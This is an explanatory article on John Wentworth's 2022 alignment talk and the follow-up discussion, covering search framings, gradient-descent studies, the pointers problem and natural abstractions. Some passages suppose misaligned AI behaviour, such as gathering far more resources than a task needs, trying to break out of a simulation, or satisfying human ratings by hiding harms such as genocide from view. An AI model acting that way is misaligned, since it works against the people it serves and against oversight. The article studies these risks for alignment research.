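# John Wentworth's 2022 talk "The Big Picture Of Alignment"

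## The two talks and the ideas they assume

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, including the many things they never think to write down. In February 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher, posted a two-part video talk called "The Big Picture Of Alignment" on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the theoretical writing on alignment appears. He explains what kind of problem he thinks alignment is and where he thinks the main difficulty lies.

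The first half went up on 21 February 2022 and the second, *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, on 25 February. Each post consists of a short outline and a video. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety for a general audience, edited both recordings. Miles and two other alignment researchers, Adam Shimi and Alex Flint, ask Wentworth questions in them.

Wentworth called the talk "not-at-all polished" and posted it because he knew of no decent write-up for a good deal of the material, mostly in the first half. For most topics in the second half, he linked to his own older posts. When a reader asked in the comments under *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* whether the video added anything to those posts, he answered that only a few minor things were new, but that there was little in the posts about how the pieces connect. He also apologised for rushing the early topics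 of the second half to leave time for the last one, which he wrote had suited his live audience but probably would not suit most later viewers. A commenter ordered a transcript of the first half from the transcription service Rev and posted the link.

Wentworth deliberately left out two popular subjects, timelines (forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive) and takeoff scenarios (accounts of how fast it would improve from there), because he wanted to cover only the technical problem. The talk came two months after "The Plan", the post that laid out his research agenda, and he has kept working on the same questions since. Posting as johnswentworth, he published an update to "The Plan" on December 31, 2024, and in April and May 2025 he offered cash bounties for solutions to open problems about "natural latents", a mathematical concept developed from the ideas in the talk's second half.

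### Where Wentworth started

Wentworth came to alignment through biology and economics, though he had known the field's ideas for a decade. In college he read the Sequences, the essay series by Eliezer Yudkowsky from which LessWrong grew, and in 2019 he attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In May 2022, Daniel Filan interviewed him for *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. When Filan asked what people fail to understand about agency, Wentworth used a bacterium as his first example.

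*E. coli* can find sugar by swimming toward higher concentrations of it. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of water, the concentration falls with distance from the cube. A single cell has trouble detecting this difference because any one measurement at so small a scale is very noisy, so it tracks the concentration over time. Sensors on its surface change chemically when they meet sugar, and a second mechanism slowly resets them if the concentration stays the same. The state of the sensors therefore reflects whether the concentration is rising or falling. While it rises, the cell keeps swimming. When it falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. This brings all the bacteria in the tray to the cube fairly quickly.

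Biologists describe the bacterium as an agent that collects information, keeps an internal model of its surroundings and makes decisions to achieve something. Their mathematical models are dynamical systems, which are equations for how a large number of chemical quantities change from moment to moment, with the occasional feedback loop. The equations contain no explicit goals, decisions or internal model. A computer can easily run them, but Wentworth found that nobody could work out from them what the cell's goal is, or which part of the chemistry is its internal model of the world. He compares this to looking inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, which is also a huge mass of numbers that people talk about as though it were trying to do things.

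Around the same time, Wentworth was asking a similar question about financial markets. Economists often treat a market as if it were a single agent with preferences, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. It relies on the idea of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the agent. Suppose a walker rates staying dry without carrying an umbrella at 10, staying dry with one at 8, and getting soaked at 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 7 on average and taking it is worth 8, so an agent that maximises this average, called expected utility, takes it. According to coherence theorems, an agent that avoids certain sure losses acts as if it maximised expected utility. According to the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a well-functioning market. Together, these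 ideas suggest that the market should have a utility function, and Wentworth tried to find it.

Instead, he found a result in economics about the "non-existence of a representative agent". Even an ideal market, one from which nobody can pump money, need not have a utility function, because the trades it will accept can depend on its history. In Wentworth's example, the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. If the trading along the way has left most of the wealth with people who favor Apple, the market may now give up an Apple share only in return for two Google shares. If the wealth has ended up with other traders, the market may exchange the shares one for one. The total holdings are identical in both cases, so no utility function defined on the holdings can account for the difference. The coherence theorems implicitly assumed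 that preferences do not depend on history.

Filan asked why anyone worried about very powerful AI should study bacteria and stock markets, since such an AI would presumably be closer to an ideal agent than either. Wentworth answered that the ideal is a limit that real agents approach to different degrees, and that researchers need to get their ideas about the limit from somewhere. When a real system resists exploitation but doesn't fit the theorem, he takes that as a strong hint that the theorem needs repair. He also expects to have to work out agency, optimisation, intelligence and world models more or less together, as Newton could only be sure of force, mass and acceleration once he had the equation relating them.

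### Searching, and what it takes to search

On AXRP, Filan said that people think some ways the world could go are better than others, and that the aim of alignment is for AI systems to learn this ranking and bring about worlds that rank highly. Wentworth called this "basically okay" as a statement of the problem, but pointed out that it doesn't include a way to solve it. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI how to make an exotic material. The person wants a working recipe, but also wants the AI not to turn the whole earth into solar panels for the energy, and probably hasn't thought to mention that.

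In the talk, he recasts this as a search problem. A *search space* is the set of all candidate solutions to a problem, such as all possible programs or all possible plans. A combination lock with six digits has a search space of one million settings, one of which opens it. *Optimisation* means selecting candidates from a search space because they do well by some measure. A delivery driver with ten stops can visit them in 3,628,800 orders. Choosing one of the shorter routes is optimisation, whether the driver does it by thinking or a computer does it by trying out routes.

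Selecting anything requires information, which Wentworth measures by how far it narrows the search. A *bit*, as he uses the term, is enough information to cut a search space in half. If someone knows the combination of the lock but will answer only yes or no, 20 questions are enough to find it, provided that each splits the remaining settings evenly. Twenty halvings narrow 1,048,576 options to one.

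The same arithmetic explains why he spends so much time on "high-dimensional" spaces, in which a candidate can vary in many separate ways. Such a space can be far too large to search blindly, yet a modest amount of the right information can be enough to find a particular candidate. A machine with 300 on-off switches, for example, has about 2 × 10^90 possible settings, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody will ever find a particular setting by trying them in turn, but 300 well-chosen bits would identify it.

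Training a neural network is also a search, in this case through the possible values of the network's parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers nearly always conduct this search by *gradient descent*. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its output is the input multiplied by w, and its only training example has the input 2 and the correct output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2. The slope of the squared error shows that raising w will reduce the error, so the procedure raises w in proportion to the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w goes to 1.8, then 2.28, and continues in shrinking steps towards 3, where the error is zero. Real networks have billions of weights. The procedure adjusts all of them at each step, and the usual "stochastic" version estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples. Wentworth groups gradient descent with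 natural selection, as another process that selects systems for doing something well and so ought to leave recognisable marks on what it produces.

The last term concerns what happens inside a selected system. People, and perhaps AI systems, carry a *world model*, an internal account of how things work that they use to make predictions. Some quantities in the model correspond to direct observations, while others, called *latent variables*, have to be inferred. For example, a teacher sees a pupil's test answers and infers the pupil's grasp of fractions, because it explains the pattern of right and wrong answers and predicts how the pupil will do on the next test.

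### The course of the argument

Wentworth opens the first half with exercises meant to build intuition for high-dimensional spaces. In one, he argues that optimisation compresses information "by default", in that a search over many parameters tends to end at solutions that depend on only a few of them. Another exercise has 100 turns, and the options on each turn are to take a dollar, do nothing, buy an apple or buy a banana, with a rule against ending in debt. Most of the permitted sequences include taking the dollar many times. Wentworth thus gets a result similar to *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, especially resources, but he gets it by counting sequences, without assuming an agent.

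He then describes alignment in the same terms, without referring to AI. The central challenge, in his account, is to get enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space down to solutions compatible with them. He holds that, under this framing, it hardly matters whether the future brings one dominant AI or many competing ones, or whether the AI is an "oracle" that only answers questions. Next he makes a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from round numbers) of how complex human values are. The estimate depends on a distinction between the values themselves and their *generators*, the inborn machinery that produces them from experience. The final topics are coherence arguments, in the form Wentworth thinks they should take, and subagents, where he returns to the market as a system composed of several agents, each with its own preferences.

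Wentworth begins the second half by asking how a model can represent a world much bigger than itself. His answer is that a program can be a compressed description of an enormous, even infinite, web of causes and effects, so long as the web repeats itself. For example, a few lines of code can describe an endless grid by stating how each square affects its neighbours. Such a model can even represent a world that contains the model. Nobody could compute the whole model, so it has to be "lazy", working out a part only when a question requires it, and it needs efficient inference methods.

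After discussing world models, Wentworth turns to what he considers "the single most important barrier to alignment", the pointers problem. The problem is that the inputs to human values are latent variables in people's world models, and an AI's objective has to refer to those variables somehow. He also briefly lists other questions about the "type signature" of human values, a programmer's term for the kinds of input a function takes and the kind of output it returns, but says he is not really the right person to discuss them.

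The last topic is abstraction, which Wentworth had hurried through the others to reach. He also calls it ontology identification, and it concerns how the high-level objects in a model, such as trees or water bottles, relate to the physical world. His working conjecture is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, LessWrong's reference page on the idea, divides it into two claims. The first is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself, and these small summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that many different kinds of mind will learn to reason with roughly the same concepts. Wentworth summarizes the argument starting about an hour and a half into the second video.

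## Alignment as a search through a vast space of possibilities

### Getting enough bits about human values

Wentworth doesn't think people can find an AI system or plan compatible with human values by looking over the candidates and picking a good one. He argues that far more candidates look good than are good, so he emphasizes getting bits of information about human values.

Suppose a plan has to meet 30 independent conditions, half of all plans meet any given condition, and people know how to check only 20 of the conditions. On average, about one plan in a million will pass all 20 checks, and one in 1,024 of those will also meet the other ten conditions. A longer search finds more plans that pass, but the proportion of them that meet all 30 conditions stays the same.

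A commenter under the first video illustrated the argument with sorting programs. Hardly any random text is a program. Of the programs that compile, pass a few tests and look right to a reader, most still fail on some unusual input, such as a list that is already in order. The commenter added that running an AI in a simulation to see whether it tries to break out is just another test of this kind.

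During the talk, Rob Miles asked how people ever accomplish anything if the space is so vast and working solutions so rare. The question went unanswered, and a commenter, Zack, raised it again below the video. Wentworth replied that it needed an essay of its own, or several, and suggested that readers think about where people get all their bits from.

One reader who tried to answer pointed to culture, because most people copy methods that others have already found, and the first person to grow crops may have been lucky. The same reader mentioned mental simulation, which lets someone predict what a bowling ball will do when it falls off a building without having seen it happen. Another reader thought that everyday problems are much smaller than they look because people solve them with high-level concepts. For example, a manager can tell a team what to do without specifying any muscle movements.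 For hard scientific problems, this reader pointed to repeated trials, as when a drug company tests thousands of compounds on a disease.

The drug company can measure what it cares about, whereas Wentworth thinks people can't yet measure human values. But his argument also depends on the conditions people can't check being largely unrelated to the ones they can. If a plan that passes the 20 checks has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the other ten conditions, about a third of the passing plans are sound, instead of one in 1,024. The commenter with the sorting programs accepted that a simple program that passes a good range of tests almost certainly works, and asked what the equivalent would be for a plan that preserves human values, but nobody in the thread had an answer.

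Another commenter thought the framing missed the hardest part. The commenter read Yudkowsky as saying that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI bring about any particular final outcome, good or bad. The commenter argued that information about human values is easy to find, since almost any web page contains some, but that people don't know how to turn it into an AI with particular effects on the world.

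Wentworth answered that these were the same problem. He argued that if people can't use something to narrow the search, they don't have information about its target. The commenter objected that this isn't the technical meaning of "information". In information theory, a channel's capacity limits how many different messages it can carry, but doesn't determine what the receiver can do with them. For example, two people with an excellent channel but no common language still have to translate each other's messages.

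Wentworth then wrote, as a partial concession, that Claude Shannon's formula measures the amount of information but not what it is about. In those terms, the difficulty lies more in getting bits that are "about" human values than in getting enough bits. He suspected this was why his explanations seemed confusing.

This changes the main claim quite a lot. Everyone knows that each yes or no about a combination lock refers to the combination, but establishing that reference is the hard part with human values, and a count of bits is a poor measure of how hard it is. Treating reference as the hard part also brings Wentworth close to the commenter's position, because a method for making an AI's objective refer reliably to something in the world is much of what one would need to aim an AI at anything. He agreed that if people could state a goal in natural abstractions, aiming an AI at it wouldn't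 be a problem about human values.

### Resources without agents

The apple and banana game, with its 100 turns, four options and rule against a negative final balance, is simple enough to work out in numbers. Assume that each fruit costs $1 and that there is no limit on purchases. Without the rule about the balance, a typical sequence would contain each action about 25 times. It would earn $25, spend $50 and end $25 in debt, so the rule excludes it. A sequence that breaks even has some number k of turns taking money, k turns buying fruit and 100 − 2k turns doing nothing. The number of such sequences is

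100! / (k! × k! × (100 − 2k)!) × 2^k

where the last factor is there because every purchase can be an apple or a banana. The count is highest at k = 37. The most common kind of permitted sequence therefore takes money on 37 turns, buys fruit on 37 and does nothing on 26. Nobody in the example wants money, but the share of turns spent taking it has risen from a quarter to well over a third.

In the talk, the game also had the goal of getting three apples. One commenter pointed out that this goal is irrelevant and could mislead people about where the push towards money comes from, since all the pruning comes from the balance rule. Wentworth agreed and added that, for this purpose, something counts as a resource if amounts of it add up and having more of it allows more actions. He expects the argument to apply to any problem with roughly that structure.

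The average permitted sequence ends with only about $2 in hand, so the count shows a tendency to earn what one spends. This falls well short of the usual worry about instrumental convergence, that an AI would gather far more resources than its task requires.

A second commenter questioned the counting because it treats every permitted action sequence as equally likely. Developers get an AI's behaviour by training a network, not by drawing sequences at random, and Wentworth had just argued that training favours simple solutions. The commenter expected a network trained on the apple game to learn to alternate between taking a dollar and buying an apple, which they thought looked more like a program told to fill a picture with dogs than like power-seeking.

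That pattern takes money on half the turns, more than the typical random sequence does, so a preference for simplicity doesn't necessarily reduce resource-seeking. But doing nothing 100 times is also permitted and is about as simple as a sequence can be. Once simplicity matters, the number of sequences no longer predicts much, and resource-seeking depends on what the training rewards.

### Whether optimisation compresses by default

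Wentworth claims that optimisation compresses information by default, and his argument for this also relies on counting. A machine with 100 on-off switches might work in either of two ways. The first needs 30 particular switches to be in the right position and leaves the other 70 free, so 2^70 settings achieve it. The second needs 60 switches to be right, so only 2^40 settings achieve it. The first way has about a billion times as many settings, so a working setting picked at random will almost certainly use it. Everything that matters about the machine is then compressed into 30 switches.

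A commenter applied this to a network with a layer of 100 neurons, trained on data that a layer of 30 could fit perfectly. The commenter agreed that a random choice among the perfect solutions would probably leave most of the network free.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves something close to this. If one draws random weights for a wide network until it classifies all the training data correctly, and a much narrower "teacher" network could have produced the labels, the wide network will usually classify new examples correctly too. The number of training examples it needs depends mainly on the size of the teacher.

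This is because a wide network can copy a narrow "teacher" network in many ways. Suppose the wide network has ten inputs, 100 neurons and one output, for a total of 1,100 weights. To copy a teacher with 30 neurons, 30 of its neurons must have the same incoming weights as the teacher's, which fixes 300 weights. The 100 outgoing weights are also fixed, because 30 must match the teacher's and the other 70 must be zero so that the spare neurons don't affect the output. The remaining 700 weights can take any value.

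But developers don't train networks by random draws, which was the commenter's main objection. Gradient descent moves step by step from a starting point, so what it finds depends on the paths available. If each weight is a 16-bit number, the most compressed solution might pack 16 bits of information into a single weight, and the slightest change to that weight would ruin the solution. The commenter expected training to avoid such fragile solutions and settle in broad, flat regions where many nearby settings also do well. Networks in those regions would spread their information over many weights, and the commenter was unsure in what sense that is compression.

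Wentworth replied that flatness and compression are the same thing. If the weights can vary in many directions without harming performance, then all the information needed for good performance must lie in the few directions in which they can't vary. These directions don't have to match individual weights. For example, if a network works whenever two of its weights add up to 6, neither weight can change alone, but both can change together in the one direction that keeps their sum at 6. The commenter accepted the point about directions but still worried that gradient descent might rarely find solutions that are flat in most directions and extremely steep in the rest.

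Wentworth cited an experiment as evidence on whether the result of a search depends on the path it takes. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues asked whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds the same solutions as random sampling. In their main test, they used 10,000 images to train a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from different random starting weights, stopped each run once the network got every training image right, and recorded how it labelled 100 new images. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label 100 images as even or odd.

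Drawing random weights until a network fit 10,000 images was impractical, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the result with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers. Gradient descent and random sampling agreed closely, with average errors on new images of 1.88 per cent and 1.61 per cent. The labellings that both methods found made up 97.7 per cent of the trained networks and 99.96 per cent of the random samples, and a few tens of labellings accounted for most of the total. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, other kinds of network and a dataset of film reviews.

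Wentworth concluded from this that training methods are "not actually very path-dependent in practice". One result in the same study suggests when that might fail. Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to 20 per cent of the training images, which makes it harder for a few simple solutions to dominate. The average error rose to 13.4 per cent for gradient descent but only 5.8 per cent for random sampling, and the labellings found by both methods now accounted for just 24.3 per cent of the trained networks. They explain this by arguing that good solutions must vastly outnumber bad ones before that advantage can outweigh everything else that affects training.

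Another criticism is that the infinite-width approximation doesn't directly apply to practical networks, as *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) notes. The paper also describes two later studies with conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until small networks fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues, who used far more data and a method from physics, found that typical networks that fitted the training data perfectly often did at least as well as trained ones.

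Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, which makes the number of possible networks finite, and estimated how many of the networks that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on new data. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, their basic network got 28.5 per cent of new images right under random sampling and 58.7 per cent under gradient descent. With 300 images the figures were 66.6 and 83.2 per cent, and with 600 they were 75.0 and 88.5 per cent.

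The gap generally shrank as the data grew, which favours Wentworth, since modern systems train on far more than 600 examples. But for a deeper network on the same digits, it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, random sampling was still 5 to 14 points behind in every comparison, and nobody has run the test on anything near the size of a modern model.

How well random sampling generalises also depends on the network's shape. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, which theorists often use as a simplified model of a network. They proved that random sampling becomes no better on new data than ignoring the training data as the layers get wider, but approaches perfect performance as the number of layers grows. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.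 Large networks are both wide and deep, so the two theorems have opposite implications for them.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) wrote that singular learning theory gives "the right mental picture" of how networks learn. The theory relates what a network learns to the geometry of its good solutions, including how many directions the weights can move in without making the solution worse. A commenter then sharpened the original objection, replying that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent only gets information from the settings it passes through.

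In the commenter's example, a solution has 1,000 parts. If no part helps until all are in place, gradient descent does no better than a random search, and the expected time grows exponentially with the total number of parts. If the network can learn the parts in groups that each reduce the error a little, the time grows exponentially only with the size of the largest group, which is 50 in the example. Similarly, a six-dial lock that clicked whenever a dial was right would take at most 60 tries to open, while a silent one could take a million. The commenter hadn't worked out the mathematics but pointed to a known case, subset parity, in which a network must report whether the number of ones in some hidden part of its input is odd. Partial answers don't reduce the error in this case, and in practice gradient descent never learns the task.

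This objection is that the number of solutions doesn't determine which one training finds, even if the count is right. Two recent experiments bear on how much the training path matters. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, all the networks learned the training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0 per cent for the smallest starting weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this spread. The spread was about four points with Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and zero with a well-tuned version of SGD.

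Wentworth's remark therefore holds up better for the methods people use in practice than for gradient descent in general. But the effect of the starting weights' size can fade even if training doesn't choose among solutions at random. Das and colleagues attribute the fading partly to regularisation, which includes penalties that keep weights small, and these penalties favour some solutions over others. A commenter on the talk asked about this in 2022.

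Language models give mixed evidence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models that differed only in their random seeds predicted the next word or word fragment. The predictions first became more similar, then diverged, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, so even similar models may differ most on cases that are rare in their training data.

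### How much of human values is inborn

Wentworth's last argument in this group is that the genome is small, so whatever people have from birth that shapes their values, and that they couldn't learn from their surroundings, must be fairly simple. Zack summarised the result as tens or hundreds of things, each about as complex as a fuzzy face detector.

Wentworth mentions the estimate in his written outline without giving the arithmetic, but the comments show its main steps. He starts with the genome and discards the genes that do ordinary biological work, such as those people share with plants. The human genome has about three billion base pairs at two bits each, so the starting figure is at most about 750 megabytes. Most of that isn't specific to what people care about.

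Zack asked whether this contradicts the complexity of value thesis, which holds that human values have no short description. Wentworth, who accepts the thesis, said the two are compatible because simple generators can produce complex values from an enormous amount of experience. Everything apart from the generators comes from the environment. If researchers could work out the generators, they could give an AI humanlike experience and have it reconstruct human values. The result would differ from human values only as much as people who grow up in similar surroundings ordinarily differ from each other.

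A comment on another LessWrong post, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, shows how a simple generator might do this. An inborn tendency to look at faces could be enough to fill a child's experience with social information. The child might then develop the ability to detect cheats through ordinary learning, without any genes specific to it.

An obvious objection is that values depend on culture as well as genes. One commenter doubted that a human raised without any culture would even be intelligent in the usual way, let alone share other people's values. Another pointed to the difference between Stone Age and modern values, which genes alone can't explain. Wentworth found the first commenter's point plausible but thought it mostly didn't affect the argument, because culture is part of the environment. Once the inborn part was worked out, an AI with data typical of a given culture should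 arrive at that culture's typical values.

The reply preserves the estimate only by relying more on the data. Somebody would have to decide what counts as a typical human environment and which culture's data to use. The commenter who raised Stone Age values also observed that AI systems already have access to human genes and to people of all ages. They lack a way to tell which differences matter and to settle conflicts between the resulting values.

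A different commenter objected to discarding the genes for "mere biology". The thyroid isn't part of the brain, but thyroid disorders affect mood, and mood affects what people value. People would probably also have different values if they saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain in their skin or went through adolescence in two days. Wentworth could treat the body as part of the environment, as he did with culture. The training data would then have to include something like pain, hormones and a slow adolescence, which existing collections of text and video don't directly record.

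The commenter also wondered how much the size of the generators matters, because an AI would need to hold human preferences in a form that lets it make decisions and compare what different people want, and a compact set of instructions for growing a person isn't in that form. The commenter with the sorting programs worried about whether anyone could confirm that a proposed set of generators was the right one, since most AI systems trained from generators that merely seem right might look good without being good. This commenter's best hope was that the real generators would be simple enough for people to understand and check directly.

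## The pointers problem and natural abstraction

### What human values refer to

Collecting information about human values requires some idea of what those values refer to. Working this out is the pointers problem, which Wentworth considers the biggest barrier to alignment. He explained it in an earlier post, *The Pointers Problem*, starting with the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking.

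A genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country in one world but not in another. Unless the AI already knows that this difference matters, its pictures of the two worlds probably won't draw attention to the genocide, and the person will rank the worlds about equally. If some pictures do show mass graves, those pictures will probably come from news broadcasts. The person will rank those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

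The AI should therefore pursue what people value in the real world, not their impression of it. Wentworth argues from four premises that even stating this goal is difficult.

Human values take latent variables as inputs. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from light and sound. They also care about differences they can't see, such as whether a smile is really a grimace.

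The second is that these variables belong to people's world models. Happiness presumably depends on the physical state of someone's brain, but nobody values an arrangement of molecules for its own sake, and people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. An AI with a perfect physical description of the world would still have to work out which parts of it correspond to happy people.

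The third is that a variable in someone's model may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world. In Wentworth's example, a person wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

The fourth is that people care about the actual state of things, not their estimate of it. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out. Convincing but false evidence of that life wouldn't fulfill the hope.

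If people value the actual state of something, their concept of it has to refer to something in the world, but the concept exists only in their heads and may refer to nothing. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another mind's model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to build it into an AI's objective.

Wentworth considers some ways around the problem. The AI could describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those instead of pictures. But people can't predict all the effects of an AI's actions, and some actions may not fit their world model. A premodern thinker, for example, couldn't have fitted genetic engineering into theirs. The AI could infer values from behaviour, but people's choices can't reveal how much they value the happiness of strangers they will never affect. An AI that adopted the human's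 world model would also adopt all of that model's mistakes, while a better model might not contain the variables that people care about.

For this argument, Wentworth treats the person as an ideal reasoner with a fixed utility function, so the difficulty doesn't come from human bias or inconsistency. He makes one major exception for an AI that purely imitates people, which he thinks has mostly unrelated problems.

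The argument also requires that a small mind can care about a world too big for it to hold. The "lazy" world models from the talk make this possible. A rule such as "every household has residents, and every resident has a mood" covers every household on Earth, even though nobody who uses it will ever think about most of them. Someone with such a model can value the happiness of all those residents without computing the total, because to make a decision they only need to know how their own actions would change it.

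### Why different minds might have the same concepts

Wentworth thinks that at least some human concepts refer to patterns in the world. Trees, for example, occur in many places, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this and use it to make predictions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea. On AXRP, Wentworth divided it into three parts: many kinds of mind will converge on a broad class of abstractions, these are mostly the ones people use, and they mostly come from the small amount of information that reaches distant places.

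Wentworth supports natural abstraction with an argument about how babies learn words. Suppose an image consists of a million dots, each black or white. There are 2^1,000,000 such images. A rule for recognising apples must label every one of them "apple" or "not apple", so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. Each labelled example at best halves the number of rules that remain. A baby who considered all the rules equally likely would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, but real babies need one or two. They must already have a strong sense of which things are likely to have words, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from.

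This is good evidence that people share expectations about concepts. It is weaker evidence about AI, because all babies have human brains, and evolution may have built in expectations that a network wouldn't have.

Wentworth accepts that good performance doesn't by itself force a system to use natural abstractions. A system could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, and decrypt the result. He expects training to avoid such solutions because it favours ones that still work when the weights or the data change a little.

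Filan asked about whales, which some biblical texts seem to describe as fish. If people can have the wrong concept and later correct it, perhaps the concept was never natural. Wentworth replied that words refer to blurry-edged clusters of similar things, and that a whale belongs partly to both the fish and mammal clusters. "Fish" is more useful for thinking about its body shape, and "mammal" is more useful for thinking about its metabolism or genome. This answer is consistent with the hypothesis, but it makes the best concept depend partly on what someone wants to predict. Wentworth also allows that some human concepts may match no natural abstraction. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can treat any mismatch as an exception.

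### The Telephone Theorem

The mathematics behind the claim about distant information starts with what Wentworth calls the Telephone Theorem, after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line.

Let X₀ be the state of some part of the world, and let X₁, X₂, X₃, … be the states of regions further and further away, each of which affects only the next. The *mutual information* I(X₀; Xₜ) measures how much someone could learn about X₀ by examining Xₜ. It can't increase along the chain, because any information about X₀ that reaches a region has to pass through the one before. It also can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From then on, each step passes on the remaining information almost perfectly. So only information that the steps in between conserve survives over long distances.

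A gas in a sealed, insulated box illustrates this, with later times in place of greater distances. Wentworth explained on AXRP how chaos destroys information on a billiard table, where each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's angle. At that rate, 30 collisions multiply a small error by about a billion. Particles in ordinary air collide billions of times a second, so even a very precise measurement of their positions soon becomes useless for prediction.

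But collisions don't change the total energy E or the number of particles N, and the box fixes the volume V. Anyone who wants to predict the gas a minute later can forget everything except these three numbers. For a simple gas such as helium, they also determine the temperature T and the pressure P:

E = (3/2)NkT and PV = NkT

where k is a constant of nature. A person, an alien and an AI would all need the same few quantities, whatever they called them.

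If human concepts are generally like this, the pointers problem becomes easier. An AI that learned to predict the world would already have variables for trees and people, so nobody would have to define a person in terms of particles. The search for human values would also be much narrower, because researchers could consider only functions of high-level things instead of functions of quantum fields.

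Somebody would still have to find the right variable inside the AI and make the AI's objective depend on it. An AI might represent both how happy people are and how happy they look, and training it on human ratings could easily make its objective depend on the wrong one. The hypothesis also doesn't help with concepts that refer to nothing, such as ghosts.

### Gaps in the theory

In 2023, three alignment researchers published a long review of this work, after checking with Wentworth that they had understood it. They wrote out a formal proof of the Telephone Theorem but thought it gave the hypothesis less support than Wentworth had suggested. The theorem doesn't show that the surviving information is small enough to be a useful summary. It also concerns the limit of infinite distance, whereas most human concepts matter only over moderate distances. For example, the speed of a rotating gear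 matters to someone standing a few feet away, but not to anyone in another galaxy.

The reviewers also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left of a room or both on the right. Each particle's position then gives information about the other's. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which may have no information in common.

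Another gap is how minds store information. Two systems can contain exactly the same information in such different forms that no feasible computation could translate between them, as with a message and its encrypted version. If people and an AI shared an abstraction only in this sense, it wouldn't help anyone understand the AI. The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiments almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

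Wentworth agreed with much of this and admitted he had been overexcited when he made one of his claims. He disagreed about the choice of variables, because he thought the way physical influences travel from place to place gave a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. He also told the reviewers that a proof he had announced in 2022 was wrong. It was supposed to show that natural abstractions lead to a mathematically convenient family of probability distributions, and he now thought there was an 80 per cent chance that the claim itself was false.

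### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, avoid infinite distances by starting from a finite number of parts of the world, X₁, X₂ and so on. With two parts, a variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Mediation means that someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part from seeing the other. In the second condition, H(Λ | X₁) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁, and ε is a small number. Redundancy therefore means that either part alone nearly determines Λ.

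Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the other 500. If the first batch has 350 heads, one should expect about 350 in the second. But if one already knows the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first batch doesn't improve the prediction, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch is usually enough to estimate the bias to within about four percentage points.

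The batches need to be large because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same kind of grouping for 1,000 rolls of a die. A cruder variable than the bias is whether the coin favours heads. Either batch will nearly always show this unless the coin is almost fair, so the variable largely satisfies redundancy. But it fails mediation, because someone who knows only that the coin favours heads can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.

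Wentworth and Lorell's basic theorem is that if Λ satisfies mediation and another variable Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. Either part alone reveals Λ′, so the parts share that information, and they share no information once Λ is known. The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose a coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely. Λ is the coin's bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median. According to the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

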